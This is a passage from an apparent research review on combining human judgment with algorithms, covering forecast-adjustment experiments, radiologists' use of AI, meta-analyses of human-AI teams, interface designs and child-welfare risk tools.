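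This was a harsh test, since all participants in each setting saw the same model and its accuracy varied only with the cases they received. Most never learned the outcomes, so they could hardly know whether the model had done well on their 40 cases. And if a borrower with good credit loses his job and defaults, nobody could have predicted it from his file. The results show that confidence is a poor guide to when to override a prediction, at least for people with no special knowledge of the case, but they don't show that people are unable to judge any algorithm.

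The direction of the changes also gives little sign that participants could tell when the model was wrong. In every group, participants on average predicted higher risks than the model for Black defendants and lower risks for white defendants, although the model's risk estimates were well calibrated.

People who learned the result after each case did worse than people who saw only the model's predictions. Many began to answer as if they had to name the outcome rather than its probability, and their estimates moved toward 0% and 100%. When the cases were defendants, the share of people who gave exactly the model's prediction fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% afterwards. A single default is almost no evidence about whether 30% was a good estimate, but it can easily make the estimate look wrong.

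A warning that a risk score may be wrong doesn't help a judge identify the defendants for whom it is wrong. Still, courts sometimes assume that people can recognize such errors. Green and Chen cite *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a notice about the limitations of a commercial risk score and told courts to use their discretion when assessing it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

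Professionals with valuable private information can also combine it badly with an algorithm's output. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from real patients. They saw the image alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included vital signs, lab results and the reason for the X-ray, none of which the AI had. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists.

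The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so this private information was useful. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and its predictions moved their answers closer to its own. But the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy on average, and they slowed the radiologists down by about 4%. They improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

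The AI scored .85 on a measure of how well it separated patients with a condition from those without it, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading would have scored modestly higher, at .88.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing gain with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

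log-odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds

A person who correctly combined the AI's evidence with her own would have b = 1 (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d = 1 (the weight on her own), and would count the AI's evidence only for what it adds to her own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same image.

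Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% probability that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the condition because it is above the 20% base rate. But the radiologist has already taken the image into account, and the AI's estimate from the same image is lower than hers, so she should probably lower her estimate. With the weights above, she instead raises it to about 62%.

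Giving the AI too little weight would only have reduced its benefit. Double counting can move a radiologist in the wrong direction, which explains why uncertain predictions did harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in theory, with a decision maker who has private information but combines it imperfectly with the AI's advice. The mistake is easy to make outside medicine too. A hiring manager who raises an algorithm's prediction because of an excellent test score will count the score twice if the algorithm already used it.

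About half of the radiologists (48%) improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who improved, but that radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking, likewise found that people gave an AI too little weight mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, rather than because they underrated the AI.

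In the radiology experiment, the best arrangement would have sent most patients either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would have been better off with a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

### Which partner was better to begin with

The radiologists' results are fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

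The results depended strongly on which partner was more accurate. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the difference:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
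| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Simple arithmetic points the same way. If h is the person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and their errors are unrelated, then in cases where only one of them is right, the person is the one who is right with probability:

h × (1 − a) ÷ [h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h)]

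A person who always trusted herself in such cases would be right 61% of the time for the birds and 31% of the time for the hotel reviews. The reviews still left plenty of room for improvement, because if the errors were unrelated, either the person or the algorithm, or both, would have been right on 88% of them. But people could not tell which one was right.

Results also varied by type of task. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27 standard deviations when the task was to choose between given options. They did better by 0.19 standard deviations when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results. Explaining the AI's output or stating its confidence made no measurable difference on average.

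Explanations may work only if people can check them against results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answers. When participants got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, although the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

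This evidence is encouraging but weak. No experiment in the set randomly varied feedback, so the tasks with feedback may have differed in other ways. Green and Chen did assign feedback at random in their experiment, and it made predictions worse. The results may differ because a bird's correct name shows clearly who was right, while one defendant's missed hearing does not. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and most hiring and court decisions produce such feedback.

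### Corrections to newer models

As models improve, a user's disagreement becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. If the AI in the bird task were 95% accurate instead of 73%, and people's accuracy stayed at 81%, the person would be right in only 18% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right, down from 61%. People would have to be much more selective about their corrections to improve on the AI's answers.

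*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how much human corrections could raise an AI's accuracy on 1,886 questions, including factual questions, long documents and deception detection. The AI was right on 68.9%. On another 8.9%, the AI was wrong and people were right, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 77.8%. A rule that used people's answers when the AI was unsure reached only 69.3%, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

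In the same research, people answered questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, not from overriding wrong ones.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar pattern in 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. People and models made different mistakes, so there was considerable room for them to correct one another. But when people received AI assistance, they corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. An organization that measures only overall accuracy could therefore miss a decline in its staff's ability to catch errors.

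Formulas that combine people's answers with the AI's can show whether the people's answers still contain useful information. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), adding a person to a team of one or two machines improved its performance, even in a condition where most of the machines were better than the people. In the study by Shi and colleagues, similar combinations performed little better on average than the better single source. The tasks differ too much to prove a trend, but the small gain in the newer study is what one would expect if models now know most of what people can contribute to such questions.

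More accurate AI might also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview, describes an experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In another experiment, radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they saw wrong suggestions presented as an AI's. Experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell.

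However, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found no sign that a better model makes people more gullible. It compared people working with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. With GPT-4o, people changed a wrong answer to a right one on 29% of tasks and a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6%. With Llama, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. Llama's users switched to wrong answers more often almost entirely because Llama was wrong more often, on 58% of the questions compared with 31% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o made an error, its users were no more likely to accept it than Llama's users were to accept one of Llama's. On these tasks, people therefore benefited from the better model despite their limited ability to spot its mistakes.

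Private information loses less of its value as models improve. A more accurate forecasting model still can't account for the lemonade offer if nobody has entered it, so the planner's correction of 200 crates will help as much as before. But many newer systems can read emails, calendars and marketing plans, so information that only the planner had last year may be in the model's inputs this year. If the offer is already included and she still adds 200 crates out of habit, she will make the forecast worse.

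## Can an interface keep the useful adjustments and prevent the harmful ones?

An interface can prevent some harmful adjustments, but simple rules about the size of a change work badly. When researchers banned small changes to sales forecasts, many people entered larger ones instead, and the average error rose from 23.4% to 27.1%. Advice about when to adjust had no measurable benefit because people mostly ignored it. Asking users only for information the algorithm lacks looks more promising. Letting users edit the algorithm's rules can also help, but only if their knowledge applies to the cases the algorithm will be used for.

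### Banning small changes

At the manufacturers that Fildes and Goodwin studied, small changes to forecasts often made them less accurate, while large ones tended to reflect real information. A company might therefore block small changes. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested this idea and a gentler alternative with 130 business students in Sydney.

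The students played forecasters at a company that supplies supermarkets. For each of 41 months, they saw past demand, the software's forecast and a message board, and decided whether to change the forecast. The software did not account for promotions. Nine months had a promotion, and the board showed how much similar promotions had sold. In seven others, the board showed rumors and hunches, such as a colleague's worry that rain would hurt sales. In the remaining 25 months there was no news, so the students had no good reason to change the forecast.

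One group could change the forecasts freely. In a second group, the system rejected any change of 31 units or less, or 51 units for products with erratic demand. The researchers chose these limits because nearly all past promotions had moved sales by more. A third group got advice, described below. The average errors were:

| Type of month | Software alone | Free changes | Ban on small changes | Advice |
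|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% | 23.5% |
| Rumor | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| No news | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% | 22.8% |
| All months | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% |

The ban stopped some useless changes. Based on the researchers' figures, people in the free group changed 21% of forecasts in months without news, compared with about 15% under the ban. But the ban also reduced changes in promotion months, from 76% of forecasts to about 61%.

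The ban on small changes also led people to make changes that were too large. When the system rejected a change, people entered a bigger one 35% of the time in months without news and 67% of the time in rumor months. These bigger changes made the forecast worse in 93% and 79% of cases, respectively. Suppose the software's forecast is exactly right and someone wants to add 10 units on a whim. The ban prevents 10 units of error if she gives up after the rejection, but adds 22 if she enters 32 instead. In this example, the ban reduces error on average only if fewer than about 31% of people enter the larger number.

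The changes that people enlarged after a rejection can't account for all of the extra error, because they made up only about 90 of the group's 1,804 forecasts. People probably also learned to enter large changes straight away. The system rejected fewer changes as the experiment went on, and the average change was 31% of the software's forecast, compared with 23% in the free group. More than a third of the extra error came from promotion months, when people made too few changes.

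A minimum size encourages large changes without giving anybody the knowledge that usually lies behind them.

The harm depends on how error is measured. The errors in the table are distances from underlying demand, before the researchers added unpredictable noise. When error is measured against actual demand, the ban made almost no difference (25.4%, compared with 25.1% for free changes), and advice looked somewhat helpful (22.4%). The ban did not improve accuracy on either measure.

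### Telling people when to adjust

In the third group, anyone who tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion saw a warning that the change would probably reduce accuracy. Anyone who left a forecast alone in a promotion month saw a suggestion to reconsider. Participants could ignore either message by pressing a button.

People who saw the warning still went ahead with their change more than 77% of the time. They accepted 48% of the suggestions to adjust for a promotion, which raised the share of promotion forecasts they changed to about 88%. However, the changes they made on this advice improved the forecast only 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the changes they had decided on themselves. Someone who learns from advice that a forecast needs changing may still not know how much to change it.

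The advice itself was sound. If people had been able to change forecasts only in promotion months, and had done as well in those months as the free group did, the average error would have been about 20.8%, lower than that of any of the three groups or of the software alone.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the messages because they resented unrequested advice that challenged a decision they had already made. A terse warning may also have been less persuasive than a colorful rumor. Participants even rated the system with advice as less acceptable to company forecasters than the version with the ban, at an average of 2.85 out of 5 compared with 3.35.

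The participants were students who earned nothing for accuracy, so professionals might take warnings more seriously. But they might also find rumors harder to ignore, especially rumors from their boss.

### Upper limits and required reasons

Unlike the ban on small changes, an upper limit allows them, since they rarely do much damage, and blocks large ones. In the Dietvorst experiments, such limits kept accuracy close to that of the fixed model and made people much more willing to use the model. An upper limit also gives users no reason to inflate a change.

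But those users had no information that the model lacked. In the Sydney experiment, the software's average error in promotion months was 30.2%, and unrestricted adjustments cut it to 22.7%. A tight limit on the size of adjustments would have blocked most of that improvement. If the planner who knows about the half-price lemonade can move the forecast by only 20 crates, she can correct only a tenth of the 200-crate shortfall.

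Upper limits therefore suit tasks in which users seldom know anything important that the algorithm doesn't. If users sometimes have such knowledge, a designer could allow small changes freely and require a reason for large ones. Goodwin tested required reasons in an earlier experiment, published in 2000. According to Goodwin and colleagues, requiring a reason made unnecessary changes significantly less frequent without discouraging useful ones. Asking forecasters whether they wanted to adjust the forecast also reduced unnecessary changes.

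Requiring a reason probably works better than setting a minimum adjustment size, because a person with no information can type a larger number more easily than a convincing reason. It would not stop every bad change, since people in the rumor months could have cited the rumor. But a company that stores the reasons can later check which kinds were associated with better forecasts and stop accepting the others.

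### Asking only for what the algorithm lacks

Most interfaces ask the user for a final number, so she has to judge everything again, including the past sales that the software handles better than she does. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) instead asked people how much the forecast should change to account for information they had but the algorithm did not use. They called this answer the "private information adjustment." The algorithm then uses the answer as an input, so this is a form of what Neumann and colleagues call mechanical synthesis.

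The advantage comes from random error. A simplified version of the argument compares what the company learns from each question:

whole forecast − algorithm's forecast = effect of private information + e₁ + e₂

reported correction = effect of private information + e₂

Here e₁ is the planner's random error in reading the data the algorithm also has, and e₂ is her random error in judging what only she knows. Asking for the correction removes e₁.

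Suppose the events that only the planner knows about shift sales by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of s crates. Her report contains random error with a standard deviation of n, and the formula gives the report the best fixed weight, which is s² ÷ (s² + n²). If the errors are unrelated to one another and to the events, the standard deviation of the remaining error is:

s × n ÷ √(s² + n²)

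If s is 100, e₁ has a standard deviation of 100 and e₂ one of 50, the results in crates are:

| What the company asks for | Error in the report (n) | Weight on the report | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 100 |
| Her whole forecast | 112 | 0.44 | 75 |
| Only the correction | 50 | 0.80 | 45 |

Asking the planner for a whole forecast helps here, even though the planner's forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's. Asking only for a correction to the algorithm's forecast helps considerably more.

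Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved that the gap between the two questions disappears if people are perfectly consistent. The gap grows with people's random error in handling the algorithm's data and shrinks with their random error in handling their own information. In the example, if the planner judged promotions badly, with e₂ at 150 instead of 50, the remaining errors would be 87 and 83 crates, so the choice of question would hardly matter. Experiments with students and with workers on Mechanical Turk supported these predictions.

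People can answer the question properly only if they know what the algorithm already uses, so it helps to show them a list of its inputs alongside the question. Such a list reduced error by 25% in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

People might also exaggerate. The retail forecasters who added a safety margin to their forecasts could report that margin as private information. A company can detect this by comparing the reported corrections with the algorithm's later errors. If planners report corrections of 200 crates and the algorithm's forecasts turn out to be only 100 crates too low, the formula should halve the planners' corrections.

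A harder problem to solve is that the user no longer decides the final number. A planner who learns that the formula counts her 200 crates as 100 may feel that she has lost her say. The argument for asking users only for corrections is about accuracy and doesn't address whether they would be willing to use the tool.

### Starting from the worker's forecast

Workers may also be more willing to follow an algorithm that takes their opinions into account. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi 2019; journal version 2021) tested this with a company that runs drink vending machines around Tokyo. Each week, the algorithm recommended which drinks to stock in each machine, then updated its estimates from the sales. For some workers, its first estimates for new products came from their own sales predictions.

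A simple rule of this kind, which isn't necessarily the one Kawaguchi used, would be:

estimate = (k × worker's prediction + total sales so far) ÷ (k + weeks of sales data)

The number k sets how many weeks of sales data the worker's opinion counts for. If a worker predicts sales of 50 bottles a week, the true figure is 30 and k is 4, the estimate falls to 40 after four weeks and 35 after twelve. The worker's influence is greatest before there are any sales data and fades as they accumulate, whereas a worker who adjusts the algorithm's output can make the same mistake every week.

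But a prediction that is too low can do lasting damage. The algorithm learns about a drink only from machines that stock it, so a drink with a very low first estimate may never be tried.

The algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because most workers ignored it despite having a financial incentive to increase sales. They said they ignored it mainly because of the extra work involved, according to a summary of the experiment by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). High performers were especially likely to ignore the plain advice, but they were more likely than others to follow the algorithm when it incorporated workers' predictions. A second HKUST summary (2023) describes the overall effect of including the predictions as slight.

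Kawaguchi found that the workers who did follow the advice avoided using it on busy machines and used it mostly on those with volatile sales. They may have been testing the algorithm where a mistake would cost little, but that also limited how much the advice could earn. A company that counts only how often workers follow the advice would miss this limit.

The experiment also shows that asking for workers' opinions has limits. It doesn't save them any time if refilling a machine with different drinks takes longer. The company might have gained more by having the algorithm ask workers to swap fewer drinks.

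### What the screen shows

A designer can change the information users see beforehand instead of restricting what they enter. The clothing retailer Zara did this with a tool that recommends prices for clearance sales. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the tool over seven sales seasons. One manager per country set the prices. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the tool raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but managers often ignored its recommendations after Zara introduced it more widely. In the winter sale of 2010, they followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where franchise partners did.

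Most of the departures were price cuts that the tool had not recommended. Managers were still following their old rule of cutting a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. The tool was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Suppose a store has 100 shirts and five weeks to sell them. At €20 it sells 15 a week and earns €1,500, with 25 shirts left over. At €14 it sells all 100 but earns only €1,400.

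The tool's screen encouraged the old rule, because it copied the earlier weekly reports and prominently displayed stock levels and the time until each item would run out. Zara made two changes:

- From summer 2011, the screen also showed clearance revenue so far, as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price.
- From summer 2012, it showed next to this figure what the same manager had achieved in the same week of the previous year's sale.

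The first change had no clear effect. The researchers estimate that after the second, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed was about 9.5 percentage points higher than it otherwise would have been. A revenue figure of, say, 43% probably meant little to managers until they could compare it with last year's 47%.

Zara changed the screens everywhere at once, so this was not a randomized experiment. The researchers compared the franchises with the countries where Zara owned the stores. Managers in those countries had the same screens but had also helped develop them. If franchise managers were catching up for another reason, the estimate would include that effect too. The researchers controlled for experience with the tool, which makes it less likely that franchise managers caught up just by gaining experience.

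Adherence rose most, by about 15 points, among the quarter of managers who had previously followed the fewest recommendations. It fell by about 5 points among the quarter who had followed the most. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, since managers whose adherence is unusually low or high in one season tend to move back toward their usual level in the next.

Higher adherence is useful only if the recommendations are better than what managers would have done. The 2008 trial suggests they were. Revenue relative to initial stock was also generally higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screen. The study also doesn't show whether managers gave up mainly their bad price cuts or some good ones as well.

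The number of decisions also mattered. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price to set within a product group was associated with a 2.6-percentage-point rise in the probability of departing from the tool's recommendation. Franchise managers, by contrast, were slightly more likely to follow it when they had more prices to set. A designer therefore can't assume whether a long list of decisions will push people toward the algorithm or back to their old habits.

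Other information on the screen has had mixed effects. Explaining how a model works made no clear difference to uptake in the bike-rental experiment. Information about each predictor's validity slightly helped students who were choosing weights, but not those who were adjusting predictions.

More explanation may make people feel less in control. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mostly in business, ten workplace scenarios with an AI's recommendation. Half got a short statement and half got six to eight bullet points of reasons. The students who got the bullet points rated their autonomy at 3.73 out of 5, and the others rated theirs at 3.84. After reading that many reasons for a recommendation, people who disagree with it may find it harder to overrule.

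This difference is small and was statistically significant in only two of the six scenarios tested individually. At the end, the two groups did not differ in how autonomous they felt when working with AI in general. The students were judging imaginary decisions, and the experiment did not measure whether the reasons helped them decide well. Margondai and colleagues suggest showing a summary first and letting users open the details, which seems sensible even if the effect is negligible.

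### Editing the model itself

A user who knows that a model gets some group of cases wrong can correct its output each time or correct the model once, for example by choosing its weights.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM Changer*, describe a tool for doing this. It works with generalized additive models, the curve-based kind used in the bike-rental experiment. A doctor can look at the curve for age in a model that predicts deaths from pneumonia, select the part between 81 and 87 and replace it with a gradual rise. If the contribution to risk is 0.2 at age 81 and 0.8 at age 87, a straight line gives:

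contribution at age a = 0.2 + 0.6 × (a − 81) ÷ 6

With these invented numbers, an 84-year-old's age would then contribute 0.5, whatever the original curve showed. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) gives a fuller account of the tool, which draws curves for numbers, bars for categories and heat maps for pairs of features that interact. The tool first shows the feature that affects the predictions most.

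The tool includes several checks on bad edits. One panel shows the doctor how an edit affects the model's performance as she makes it, and another shows which kinds of patient it affects. A third keeps a history of edits, where she can record her reasons and undo changes. People who adjust an algorithm's output in the ordinary way rarely get any of this information as they make a change.

However, a performance figure can mislead in two ways. If a doctor keeps trying edits until the figure improves, she may be fitting the model to quirks in the records used to calculate it, so the final model needs testing on patients whose data she didn't use. A good edit can also lower the figure. Suppose hospitals had always treated their oldest patients more intensively, so that fewer of them died. The records would make these patients look low-risk. A doctor who raises their predicted risk will make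 the model less accurate on the records but better at showing who needs treatment.

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, tested edited models on cases they had set aside. Their system presents an AI's reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as whether a house is more than 50 years old. When the user changes the flowchart, the system converts it back into a neural network. The 43 participants, recruited from a university, worked on predicting people's incomes, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the AI's flowchart, another could edit it by hand, and a third could also ask the AI to improve their edits.

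For each task, the researchers split the data into two parts with different patterns. They trained the AI on one part and gave participants a rule derived from the other, which served as their expert knowledge. The final models had the following accuracy on test cases from each part:

| | Cases like the AI's training data | Cases like the participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
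| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with the AI's help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing made the model more accurate on the cases participants knew about and less accurate on the others. The gain is partly due to the study's design, since participants started with a rule that suited the cases they knew about. The gain also varied considerably among the three tasks, and the interface's overall effect on those cases was not statistically significant.

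Whether editing improves accuracy depends on the mix of future cases. Based on these averages, editing with the AI's help is more accurate than leaving the model alone if more than about 26% of future cases resemble the ones the user knows about. For editing by hand, the figure is about 47%. A hospital that bought a model trained on younger patients elsewhere might well have enough such cases. A company whose model was trained on its own recent records probably wouldn't.

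The AI could fine-tune a threshold in a user's flowchart, such as the age at which a house counts as old, or rearrange the whole flowchart. Sliders let users limit how far the AI's version could depart from their own. The AI's help improved accuracy on both kinds of case and cut editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4. Participants accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, although some objected when the AI dropped a feature they considered important.

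In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that followed their own logic, even though the rules they had received were more accurate. The students often had trouble choosing thresholds and wanted help. This suggests it would be reasonable to let users decide what should matter and in which direction, and have the algorithm set the exact numbers from data.

People who could edit the rules also understood the model better. Before seeing any explanation, they correctly anticipated its predictions in 81% to 89% of cases, compared with 61% to 67% for those who could only read the rules. Some of that difference arises because they had written the rules themselves. But a user who can predict what a model will do can more easily notice when it leaves out a fact she knows.

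The flowcharts used only four or five features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people would struggle to edit a much larger model and suggest dividing it into smaller parts. They also outline a version in which a language model reads the rules and proposes changes for the user to review. They argue that language models on their own may not follow a user's reasoning consistently because the models' output is partly random.

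A recruiter who tells a language-model assistant to pay more attention to conscientiousness is also trying to edit a model, but no curve or flowchart shows her what the instruction changed. To find out, she would have to run the old and new instructions on the same past applicants and compare the results with how those people later performed.

### The designs side by side

The table shows the main effects of each design. The row on upper limits draws on the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues and the second student study by Neumann and colleagues. Cells are empty where the research described here provides no evidence.

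| Design | Uptake or adherence | Accuracy or business results | Perceived autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on changes | 68% to 71% use the model, against 47% when they can't change it | About the same as the fixed model | About the same as in holistic prediction |
| Ban on small changes | | Error of 27.1%, against 23.4% with free changes | |
| Advice on when to adjust | | Error of 23.4%, the same as with free changes | |
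| Asking only for the correction | | Better than asking for a whole forecast | |
| Listing the algorithm's inputs | | Error 25% lower | |
| Using workers' forecasts as a starting point | Slightly higher | No rise in revenue on average | |
| Showing revenue so far | No clear change | | |
| Adding last year's revenue for comparison | About 9.5 points higher among franchises | | |
| Giving detailed reasons for a recommendation | | | 3.73 out of 5, against 3.84 with a brief statement |
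| Editing the model's rules by hand | | 22 points higher on cases the user knows about, 19 points lower on others | |
| Editing the rules with the AI's help | | 26 points higher on cases the user knows about, 9 points lower on others | |

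## Are there reasons to give users control even if accuracy falls?

There are good reasons to give users control even if accuracy falls, especially when the algorithm predicts something other than what the decision should achieve, or when users live with the results themselves. At one child-welfare hotline, workers investigated Black children at a rate 7 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 18 points. People also like having the final say, though they value it much more in dating than in investing. Laws that require human control have a weaker basis because they often assume that people will catch the algorithm's errors. If people can't do that, letting them override the algorithm may only make it easier to blame them for those errors.

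### Goals outside the model

Accuracy measures how well an algorithm predicts one outcome, which may be only a proxy for the decision's goal. Workers at the Allegheny County hotline partly made up for their tool's faulty scores. That tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care and whether someone will report the child again, but the workers have to decide where an investigation would help. Suppose 60 of every 100 children in one group of families will enter foster care whatever the county does. In another group, 20 of every 100 will enter foster care without an investigation, but only 10 will with one. If the county used perfectly accurate risk scores to choose which families to investigate, it would choose the first group, where investigations would not keep any children out of foster care.

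Workers can also consider fairness. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions in the two years after the county introduced the tool with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more out of 20. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. This seemed to reduce accuracy. Judged by the outcomes the tool predicts, the workers' decisions were correct for 46.5% of children, while the tool alone would have been correct for 51.0%.

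The county then sent the researchers corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated the calculations:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 48.4% |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 50.4% |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | – |

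The workers' gap was still much smaller, but the loss of accuracy had disappeared, and the researchers no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate. So this well-known example of people giving up accuracy for fairness may not have involved any loss of accuracy.

The hypothetical policy's gap is larger partly because the policy would investigate more children. It would investigate 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% for the workers. But a much more selective policy would also have produced a larger gap than the workers did. If the county had investigated only children with the mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 points.

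The workers may not have intended to reduce the gap. Cheng and colleagues, who observed and interviewed them, found that they looked at each report as a whole and adjusted for the tool's limitations. A GroupLens blog post about the study (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant, though the tool used criminal history as an input.

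### When discretion makes things less fair

Discretion can also widen a racial gap. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study by Albright of bail hearings in which judges saw a risk score. The judges' decisions were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and judges' decisions before the algorithm was introduced. A court that lets judges override a score therefore can't assume that the overrides will make decisions fairer.

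Even in Allegheny County, the algorithm seems to have made workers' decisions more equal. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used records from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after workers got the tool. The tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from 11 points. The gap in how often the county removed children from their homes within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical," since the tool wasn't designed to work without people. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful.

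These results are compatible. Before the tool, workers investigated Black children 6 points more often than white children with the same risk score. Once the tool recommended an investigation for every family with a very high score, workers probably treated those families more alike. If workers had followed the score in every case, there would still have been a large gap, because Black children had higher scores on average.

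A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in more danger than those in another. But differences in danger explain little of the gap here. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool was introduced, Black children were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

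Another, more general objection to relying on users for values the model lacks is that an agency that knows its values can often write them into the rule. If old prison terms are irrelevant, a formula can ignore them for every family, while a worker may ignore them for only some. Discretion is easier to defend for considerations that nobody can list in advance.

A randomized trial suggests that such considerations matter. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of about five child-protection workers who decided which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although the overall rate of investigations stayed the same and the teams did not investigate children with high scores more often. Notes from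 the meetings suggest that the score drew the workers' attention to information outside the algorithm, such as recent changes in a family.

Grimon and Mills think the workers may have considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how much danger a child was in. If so, workers who departed from the score made better decisions even where they predicted foster care less accurately. However, the 21% compares workers who had the tool with workers who did not. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers couldn't test the tool without workers. They estimated from the data that the tool alone would have done worse than workers using it, but this is less direct evidence than a test would be.

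### How much people will give up for a say

People want autonomy, so a designer might count a feeling of control as a benefit in itself. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, measured how people weigh it against better results. They ran three experiments with separate samples of 210 or 211 people. (Their abstract gives a total of 841, but the three samples add up to 631.)

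Participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each offered either a better or a worse result, and either left the final decision to the participant or made it automatically. In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income at an expected profit of 3% or 21%. The second repeated this with £1 of real money. In the third, they imagined a dating service that matched people with 75% or 95% accuracy. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how much an advantage for the algorithm moved their average rating toward it:

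| Decision | Better results | Final say for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.40 points | 0.50 points |
| Investing £1 | 2.04 points | No clear effect |
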